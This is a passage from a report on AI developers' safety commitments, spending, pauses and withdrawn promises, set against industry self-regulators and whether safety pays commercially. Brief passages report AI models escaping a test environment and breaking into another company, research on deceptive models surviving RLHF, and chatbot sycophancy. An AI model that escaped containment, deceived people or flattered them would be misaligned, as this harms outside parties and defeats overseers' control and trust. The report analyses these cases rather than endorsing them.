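FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business with the public because membership is compulsory, whereas a chemical company expelled from its trade association could keep making chemicals.

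Critics object that the industry pays for its own regulator and has seats on its board. Defenders can reply that the SEC supervises FINRA and that FINRA's own rules require public board members to outnumber industry members. Mark, defending a similar body for AI, adds that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a supervised body would replace this with a formal public process.

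FINRA has also missed serious misconduct. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member when his fraud collapsed in 2008. FINRA's defenders note that he ran the fraud through an investment-advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to regulate, and that the SEC missed it too despite repeated warnings. This is a fair defence of FINRA's inspectors, but it also shows that a company can do harm through a part of its business that its self-regulator doesn't cover. An AI self-regulator that inspected only released models would have the same weakness, because models can also cause harm during testing or internal use.

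Another objection is that a private body should not have the power to close a business. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Government backing makes expulsion a powerful penalty, but it may also lead courts to insist that the government have the final say.

FINRA's overall effect is hard to measure because membership is compulsory, so there is no comparable group of brokers outside it. The nearest contrast is a voluntary SEC programme that began in 2004 and let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after companies such as Bear Stearns had failed to assess the danger of a sharp fall in house prices. But banks under compulsory supervision made similar mistakes, so a compulsory programme might also have failed.

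### Which conditions frontier AI meets

| Condition | Responsible Care before outside checks | INPO | FINRA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's accident hurts the others | Yes, through the industry's reputation | Yes, it could threaten every plant | Only partly, since customers can switch firms | Only partly, since customers can switch developers |
| Someone can observe poor conduct | The law required emissions reports, but members assessed themselves | Peers inspect plants and monitor their data | FINRA inspects firms and their trading records | Evaluators can check safeguards but can't reliably measure catastrophic risk |
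| Misconduct has consequences | The association could expel members but never did | Peer pressure, higher premiums and reports to the regulator | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Developers have no common system of penalties |
| Government stands behind the body | No | The NRC can close plants | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | Some safety duties exist, but no regulator backs an industry body in this way |

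Companies' exposure to one another's mistakes helps explain why they start these bodies, but it doesn't make the bodies effective. Chemical companies were highly exposed after Bhopal, yet their programme failed to reduce pollution. INPO was more effective because knowledgeable inspectors visited every plant and poor results had consequences. FINRA's members have less reason to fear one another's mistakes, but they face consequences under the law.

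King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, likewise concludes that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial checks, and adds that they need a forum for revising their rules. Three industries are too few to show which of these conditions are necessary, especially since INPO had nearly all of them. INPO also had few members, and regulation limited competition between them.

Frontier AI has few companies too, but the competition is much stronger. A catastrophe could lead governments to restrict every developer, so all developers have an interest in preventing one. But after a smaller accident, customers might move to a rival. INPO's members let one another's staff inspect their plants, but AI developers may be reluctant to do the same because inspections would reveal trade secrets. This reluctance may not be permanent. Before Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry was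 also fragmented, and officials later recalled each company behaving like an "island unto itself".

A greater difficulty is that AI developers have no agreed measure of danger comparable to a nuclear plant's emergency shutdowns or radiation doses. Outsiders could discover that Responsible Care was weak only because a separate law required companies to report their emissions. Without a similar duty to report AI incidents, an ineffective AI safety body might look successful for years.

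Frontier AI falls furthest short on penalties and government backing. The oil spill commission warned that industry self-policing should supplement government oversight, not replace it. One of its examples was coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations. Electricity companies that had opposed regulation offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

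The commission also thought that an industry's safety body should be separate from its lobbyists. The American Petroleum Institute wrote drilling standards while campaigning against regulations that would raise costs. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could easily meet. AI developers could avoid this without a new law by keeping a standards body separate from their political work, as the nuclear industry does with INPO.

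AI developers would probably need a law to create the kind of shared exposure that nuclear companies have. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires owners of American reactors to help pay for a serious accident at another owner's plant. Devanney argues that this requirement persuaded them to set up INPO. A similar rule for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care how safely its rivals worked.

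## What AI developers have spent, delayed and withdrawn

No law requires AI developers to report what they spend on safety, so most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Because companies announce new programmes more readily than they report on old ones, outsiders know more about what developers have promised than about what they have delivered.

### Grants and model credits

The AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research, began in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed as founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. According to the Forum, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and McGovern foundations also gave philanthropic money. The published total of more than $10 million includes these donations, so the developers gave only part of it.

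The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first. The fund's first grants went to researchers it had approached to develop tests of AI models' capabilities and risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Only research on deployed models was eligible, although models can also cause harm while a company is still testing them.

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over management of the fund. In December the Forum named 11 grantees, which the fund had selected from over 100 proposals to receive a total of more than $5 million (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). One grantee, SecureBio, tests whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Another, Apollo Research, also assesses OpenAI's models under contract. The companies' association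 now manages grants to people who may need to criticise those companies. Applicants had more assurance of independence under Meridian, although the change doesn't show that developers influence which projects win.

The fund is tiny compared with its contributors' spending. Anthropic alone had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). That is about $10 million every seven hours.

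In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made a larger offer, promising a British biosecurity programme up to £200 million ($268 million) in credits for free use of their models. CNA reported the offer alongside about £600 million of government funding. The government's package included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

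The credits have a larger face value than the new money for the institute, but the two sums are not comparable. The institute can spend cash on staff, equipment or tests of any company's models, while the credits buy only the donors' own products. The credits may also cost the donors much less than their face value. For example, if running a model costs its developer 40% of the list price and scientists use half the credits, the £200 million offer would cost £40 million. The donors might later recover some of that, because a laboratory that builds its software around Claude may become a paying customer.

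The largest sums are the least clearly tied to safety. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money between them. Anthropic's prospectus includes a $200 million commitment to study AI's effects on the economy and society, according to Hindustan Times. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei also counts a recent contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund among Anthropic's costly choices. If this means 5% of the company, it was worth about $48 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. But public benefit covers far more than AI safety, and donating shares doesn't take money out of the company's budget.

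### Computing power and staff

A developer's scarcest resources are computing power and skilled researchers. OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20% of what it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team over four years. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), that the team had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fortune relied on unnamed sources, but their account is consistent with Leike's public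 statement.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing later grows tenfold, that amount becomes 2% of the new total. A company could therefore keep such a promise in full while the share of its computing used for safety shrank every year.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that a New Yorker profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the company disbanding safety-focused teams. Altman explained the departures of safety researchers by saying that his "vibes" did not fit much traditional AI safety work.

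By September 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted 5–10% of its computing from training new models to safety work, according to Head Topics' news summary *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*. The figure covers only the computing that was shifted, so it doesn't give the total share that safety work now receives. It also can't show whether OpenAI has made up for its earlier pledge, which used a different base.

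OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The effect on OpenAI's total computing cost depends on how much the system covers. If it monitored a quarter of the company's computing, the total would rise by about 5%.

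Safety work took about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the computing used for research carried out by AI, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic published the figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measurements. The figures are weak evidence because they cover only one week, which the company chose itself, but they provide a baseline for later disclosures.

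Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025. If 6% of that went to safety work, the amount was about $440 million. This is a crude estimate, and the true figure could be much lower, because part of the $7.33 billion paid for serving customers, and the share may have been different that year. Even a quarter of $440 million would be about ten times the size of the AI Safety Fund, which suggests that developers spend much more on internal safety work than on joint grants for independent research.

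Before its November announcement, Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run its models. The further 100 or more employees include some of its senior technical leaders, according to Mathur. When a senior engineer moves, the company not only pays a salary but also loses the work that person would have done on the next model. However, some of the safety work also protects the business. One project replaces outside suppliers' software with Anthropic's own, which makes both dangerous theft and ordinary commercial espionage harder.

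### Why nobody can add it up

Company accounts report research and computing costs, but no accounting standard defines safety spending. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express article *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the prospectus, the company told investors that safety research has unclear returns and competes with model development for computing, money and researchers.

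Much of the work has both a safety purpose and a commercial one. For example, Anthropic is improving the data and training environments that shape its models' behaviour, partly to make them better aligned. A model that follows instructions more reliably is safer in some respects and is also a better product.

Two developers doing the same work could report safety shares that differ by a factor of three, depending on how they count research that serves both safety and capability. Suppose that out of every 100 hours of research computing, 6 serve only safety, 14 serve safety and capability equally, and 80 serve only capability. A company that counts all the shared work as capability reports 6% for safety. One that splits it evenly reports 13%, and one that counts it all as safety reports 20%. Anthropic says it used the first rule, which makes its 6% conservative if it classified the rest of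 the work correctly.

Even published research results can make it hard to tell progress on safety from general improvement. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined many language models' results on standard capability tests into one score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. On several popular benchmarks, including one for truthfulness, more capable models tended to score better. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, however, more capable models were more dangerous. The models in the study are now old, but the method would still help to separate safety research from general improvement.

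Delays are even harder to value because they involve no payment. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If a new model would have raised quarterly revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would reduce revenue by about $780 million, almost three times the face value of the British credits. The 10% is hypothetical, and a delay in training may not delay the release by the same amount. Still, a list of grants could miss most of what a developer gives up.

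*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring computing instead of money. Each company would log all its computing, with details such as the type of work and the type of chip. It would then adjust for differences between chips, classify each job as capabilities work or something else, and publish the shares. In the paper's two example disclosures, capabilities research takes 66% of computing at a company that isn't holding back and 20% at one that is.

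Dean and Larsen warn that this basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be pressured to exploit its loopholes. They argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, which would be enough to detect a fall from 66% to 20%, but perhaps not to check a safety share as small as Anthropic's. The method also measures restraint more directly than it measures safety work. The second company in the example uses 51% of its computing to serve customers, so a developer could cut capabilities research sharply and use the freed computing for sales.

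### Pauses and delays in 2026

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, apart from limited access that began in April. Amodei later wrote that the delay probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's critical post on the blog Tech Trenches. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

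In August OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. According to Constantin, two events prompted the decision. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. On 7 August, after internal tests of a different model, Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research systems and let testers attack them.

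OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But restricting one kind of work can shift computing to another. After OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models, their processor use fell by 59.2%, though greater use of other models offset about 85% of the drop, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. The net reduction was therefore only about 9% of the Astra-class models' earlier use. The substitute models may have been less useful for research, so progress could have slowed by more than these figures imply.

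In late September OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety tests, the Los Angeles Times reported. In October Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI limited access to GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Head Topics. Google still released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, so withholding doesn't necessarily slow development. Amodei acknowledges that internal use of new models can speed up research. Anthropic's November measures partly address this: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. It can use the model for safety, security and alignment work as soon as it clears the model for internal use.

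Older models remain available during those two weeks. If they replaced 85% of the lost work, as other models replaced most of Astra's processor use at OpenAI, Anthropic would lose about two days of AI-assisted research. The actual loss depends on how much better the new model is. Even if the waiting period barely slows research, it could be valuable because people would have time to study a model before it helped build its successor.

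The delay of at least six weeks in training the next model is a larger concession, but outsiders can't verify it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to begin. The delay was also not entirely new, since Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently chosen to put off training a new base model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches concludes that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

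Anthropic kept selling new products in the meantime, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The delay affects later models. In the November announcement, Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. That pause could cost it revenue sooner than the delay would.

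The progress lost in a six-week delay depends on how fast the company was moving. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the pace, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year before. Anthropic would also still be advancing faster than in 2025 even if it stopped for six weeks every year.

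### Promises that changed

In its safety framework of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep them safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026. The framework's new version relies on "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

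According to the same blog post, investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when the company made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew the promise. A more valuable company has more to lose by pausing, but the blogger does not claim that the valuation caused the change. Kaplan's explanation is also plausible. If one company stops and its rivals continue, less careful developers may build models that are just as dangerous.

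In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

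These clauses make a framework less useful as an assurance to rivals and governments. Competitors can rely on a company's promise to stop regardless of what others do, even if they exploit it. When every company's promise depends on the others', one careless developer can release them all from their commitments. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment is a partial safeguard, because outsiders would at least learn that the standard had fallen.

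Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is narrower than the 2023 promise, which depended on whether Anthropic could make its own models safe. Amodei believes safe AI is possible, so his statement does little to constrain what the company does now.

Anthropic kept its voluntary policy and wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" for a California law. Critics object that the legal document contains nothing binding about how the company uses models internally. A developer may reasonably avoid making an experimental practice a legal duty, but readers then have to check which document contains a promise.

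### Studies of whether companies keep their word

Fifteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used public evidence to score all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

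The scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A developer with good security might keep the details secret to avoid helping attackers. Scores also depend on which promises the researchers include. OpenAI ranked first, and its failure to deliver the promised computing did not lower its score because the 20% pledge was not one of the White House commitments.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies' conduct on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company received more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival. The grades depend partly on the experts' judgement, so large differences between companies are more informative than small ones.

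xAI's low grade fits its record on deadlines. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said a final version would follow within three months, but the final version did not appear until August. In July it had released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety report, and said the early version was experimental.

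### What led companies to act

The table brings together the commitments and actions for which some evidence of delivery exists.

| Date | Developer | Commitment or action | Reported by | What is known of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | 20% of the computing it had then secured, over four years | OpenAI | Fortune's sources said the team never came close to receiving it |
| October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies | AI Safety Fund of over $10 million | Frontier Model Forum | Two rounds of grants, the second worth over $5 million |
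| February 2025 | xAI | Final safety framework within three months | xAI | About three months late |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos held back | Tech Trenches | Some outsiders had access from April |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training | Constantin | Complete by OpenAI's account |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | 5–10% of computing moved to safety | Head Topics | OpenAI's own figure |
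| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of a new model held back after safety tests | Los Angeles Times | Internal use may continue |
| October 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Access to Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Astra limited | Head Topics | Internal use may continue |
| October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million in model credits | CNA | Depends on how much scientists use |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Training delayed at least six weeks, with over 100 more staff for safety | Mathur | Training due to begin in January |

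OpenAI's August pause is the clearest response to an incident. Its models had just broken into another company, which raised the risk of lawsuits and new laws, so a company that cared only about profit might well have paused too. OpenAI's response to the Astra test results was different because it came before that model had harmed anyone. OpenAI's safety framework seems to have influenced that response, though the recent break-in may have made managers more willing to follow the framework.

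Anthropic said at the time that it had no need to slow down. In June it had argued that a unilateral pause would be easier to arrange than a joint one but would mainly change which company led, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*. Its November delay therefore departed from its earlier position, and Amodei says no incident prompted it.

Employees and executives of AI developers have often supported a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their letter. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,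 called in September for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory rules. At almost the same time, OpenAI described how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

A company gives up little by making such appeals until someone acts on them. The appeals may still be sincere, because a company in a race can want a common rule and still hurry while there isn't one. Pachocki has since told Time that safety concerns limit OpenAI's development as much as its access to data centres does. If so, the company is already giving up some speed without a common rule.

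Anthropic's unilateral delay of Mythos is better evidence of conviction than its unilateral November delay. The Mythos delay lasted about four months, held back a finished model that Anthropic could have sold, and attracted less attention as an example of restraint. The November delay supported a public campaign for legislation, and Anthropic's share price rose on the day the delay made the news.

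Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, questioned what kind of company Anthropic was, pointing to $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the end of the promise to pause. Amodei responded by citing Mythos, strict filtering of biological information, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly, but not that Anthropic chose all of them freely.

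Both lists can be accurate. A company may give up revenue to avoid a particular danger while investing heavily to remain a leading developer. Anthropic's legal form allows it to do both. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This allows its directors to accept costs for safety but sets no minimum.

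Money probably doesn't limit Anthropic's safety work, since Mowshowitz estimates that the company had about $131 billion on hand in October. Its position relative to competitors is the more serious constraint, and every pause on record has been short enough for it to remain among the leaders. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the November delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. A long extension while Google and OpenAI kept training new models would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic is willing to fall behind.

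## Whether safety spending has paid off commercially

A developer that gives up time or revenue for safety can recover some of the loss if customers pay more for its models, investors supply capital more cheaply or skilled researchers prefer to work there. In Tsoy's model, business customers value a safer model because they bear the cost of its accidents. In practice, customers seem willing to pay for protection against harm to themselves, such as a leak of their data, but evidence that they will pay to protect anyone else is much harder to find.

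### Alignment research that improved the product

The clearest commercial success is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that safety researchers developed to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it good at answering questions, partly because a question in ordinary text is often followed by another question. In RLHF, a developer hires workers to choose the better of the model's answers and uses their choices to train a second model that predicts what people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

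In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to GPT-3's, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large. The training slightly worsened results on some standard tests, but OpenAI avoided most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text. It then used the method to build ChatGPT, a product that ordinary people were willing to pay for.

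RLHF may not remove faults that customers can't see. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic's researchers set out to build a deceptive model and test whether RLHF would remove the deception. One possibility was that the training would remove naive deception and leave the sophisticated kind. Customers would have trouble noticing the remaining deception, because a model that deceives people well gives answers they like.

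Training a model to please people can also teach it to flatter them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether users want this by giving some participants a more flattering chatbot than others, without telling them which they had. Participants with the more flattering chatbot rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for another task, though that difference could be due to chance. Customers therefore don't seem to be pushing developers towards more flattery. But the effects are tiny, and they would look the same if companies had already found the amount of flattery that users like best, which need not be the safest amount.

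Some safeguards make a model less useful. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes high-risk requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Traders Union's *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5*. Fable beats the older model by more than 10% on important tests of software engineering and office work. If the filter diverted 2% of requests and each lost a tenth of its value, the average loss of value would be 0.2%, but a security company with half its requests diverted would lose 5%.

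Paying for the filter let Anthropic sell a kind of model that it had previously limited to a small group of users. This was good business, but only because Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model off the market. A less careful developer would have saved the expense by selling the model without the filter.

### Experiments on willingness to pay

Researchers often measure demand with choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical products with different features. Wang, Min and colleagues (*Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health*, 2025) asked 957 women at a hospital in the Chinese province of Hebei about health chatbots. The women preferred chatbots that were completely accurate, free to use and protective of their privacy. Benedetti and Blasco (*How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, 2026) designed a similar experiment with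 subscriptions that vary in price, accuracy, privacy and usage limits. These features all matter to the person choosing, and neither experiment tests whether people would pay more for a chatbot that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

Hypothetical choices can also overstate demand because nobody has to pay. *PRISM-X* (2026) avoids this with real bids. Participants state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four chatbots. If a bid is at least as high as the researchers' cost, the participant buys the subscription at cost. Bidding less than the subscription is worth to them can't reduce the price and may lose them the subscription, while bidding more may make them overpay. The study concerns personalised models, but the same method could measure a safety premium if two chatbots differed only in a verified safeguard.

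The best evidence of a premium comes from an experiment on data leaks. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. On average they bid close to what the protection was worth. People who chose personalised AI bid more than that, although theory predicted they would bid less than people who avoided it.

The researchers caution that real labels may not send such a strong signal. Suppose a leak would cost someone $100 and has a 10% chance of happening. A label that guarantees no leak is worth $10 to that person, but a label that only halves the risk is worth $5, and less still if the person doubts it. An outside evaluator of AI models can't guarantee that no accident will happen, so its approval would be more like the second label.

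Trust may bring in customers without letting a developer charge them more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey in which people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee for an AI service. Each step up the trust measure multiplied the odds by 1.52, which would raise the share willing to pay from, say, 60% to about 70%. But trust was not significantly associated with how much they would pay. The survey measured trust in AI generally, so it doesn't show that customers would choose the most trusted developer.

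### Market share and revenue

Investors sometimes credit Anthropic's growth to its reputation for safety. inter.capital, an investor website, claims that the company's safety research and legal structure have made it the default choice for customers in finance, law, defence and healthcare. The claim about defence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work. The site also cites what it calls independent survey data, in which Claude has 42–54% of companies' AI coding work and OpenAI has about 21%. It does not name the survey's funder, but the figures match those published in 2025 by Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

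Payment records are better evidence of market share. According to Ramp data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026. Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, so its data cover only its own clients. The data also don't show why companies bought what they did.

Anthropic's growth has several explanations other than safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to an early focus on business customers. PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending at least 40% more each year, so revenue would have grown quickly even without new ones. According to The New Republic, Anthropic told investors that people who use Claude on their own often persuade their employers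 to buy it. About a fifth of its revenue comes from two business clients. One AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, which raised revenue for reasons unrelated to safety.

The timing doesn't fit a safety explanation very well either. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times as high as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German article about the shares. The company was already known for safety a year earlier, so its reputation alone can't explain the increase. Growth slowed during that quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes to several unpopular versions of Claude Opus, competition from OpenAI's impressive Astra, and customers' objections to how Anthropic stored data from Fable. Customers seem to have responded mainly to the quality of the models. The data storage was the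 only safety measure on his list, and it drove customers away.

### A safeguard that customers rejected

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would store all prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days. It argued that skilled attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange once and then deletes it will miss the pattern. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes the company's warning that the policy could "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

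Competitors did not follow Anthropic in storing customer data. OpenAI announced in August that eligible businesses could use its most advanced models with no stored data, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Many of Anthropic's customers in regulated industries accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. Adding another company that held their data would have required them to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

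Anthropic spent months redesigning the safeguard with more than 100 customers and began releasing the new version in late November. Customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for 15 minutes. If it finds signs of an attack, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but only the customer can read the data and decide what to do.

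The redesign removed much of the commercial cost and kept part of the protection. It should still catch a thief who uses a bank's stolen password, because the bank wants to stop the thief. It offers less protection if the customer misuses the model, since Anthropic can't investigate the alert. The 100 customers included every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. But they were large buyers that volunteered, so their views may not represent the wider market.

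### Revenue lost on withheld models

Amodei wrote in November that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but he did not give a figure. The cost can be roughly estimated for Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. If revenue came in evenly within each quarter, the company took in about $11 billion from February to May. If Mythos would have added 10% to that, which is a guess, the delay cost about $1.1 billion in revenue.

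Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, while its best model, Mythos, was off general sale. The delay didn't stop the business from growing, though revenue might have grown even faster if Mythos had been on sale.

The announcement may also have worked as advertising, because describing a model as too dangerous to release tells customers that it is powerful. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who consider such warnings marketing, noting that Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails, only two months after announcing Mythos. The quick release also fits Anthropic's explanation that it needed time to build the guardrails, and a company can benefit from the publicity even when its reasons for holding back a model are sincere.

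### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after the company announced its training delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, which added about $190 billion to the company's value. If the shares rose because investors welcomed the delay, the safety premium would be very large.

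Economists test such claims with an event study, which estimates how much a share would have moved without the news. The usual method first measures how the share has moved with the market in the past:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average return when the market doesn't move, and β is how much the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return, and the researcher attributes it to the news if nothing else important happened.

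*Multi-Label Topic Model for Financial Textual Data* (2023), for example, uses a year of past returns to estimate α and β, and requires at least 73 days. Anthropic had been trading for only six days before the announcement, too few for a reliable estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 1.45% on 30 November. If α was zero, the abnormal return was about 14.4% with a β of 1 and about 11.5% with a β of 3. The market as a whole therefore accounts for only a small part of the rise.

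Ordinary fluctuations could account for much more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and had fallen below their $83 offer price by 24 November. They then gained 11% on the Friday before the announcement. If the standard deviation of the share's daily returns was 8%, an abnormal return of 14.4% would be 1.8 standard deviations, just short of the level researchers usually require to rule out chance.

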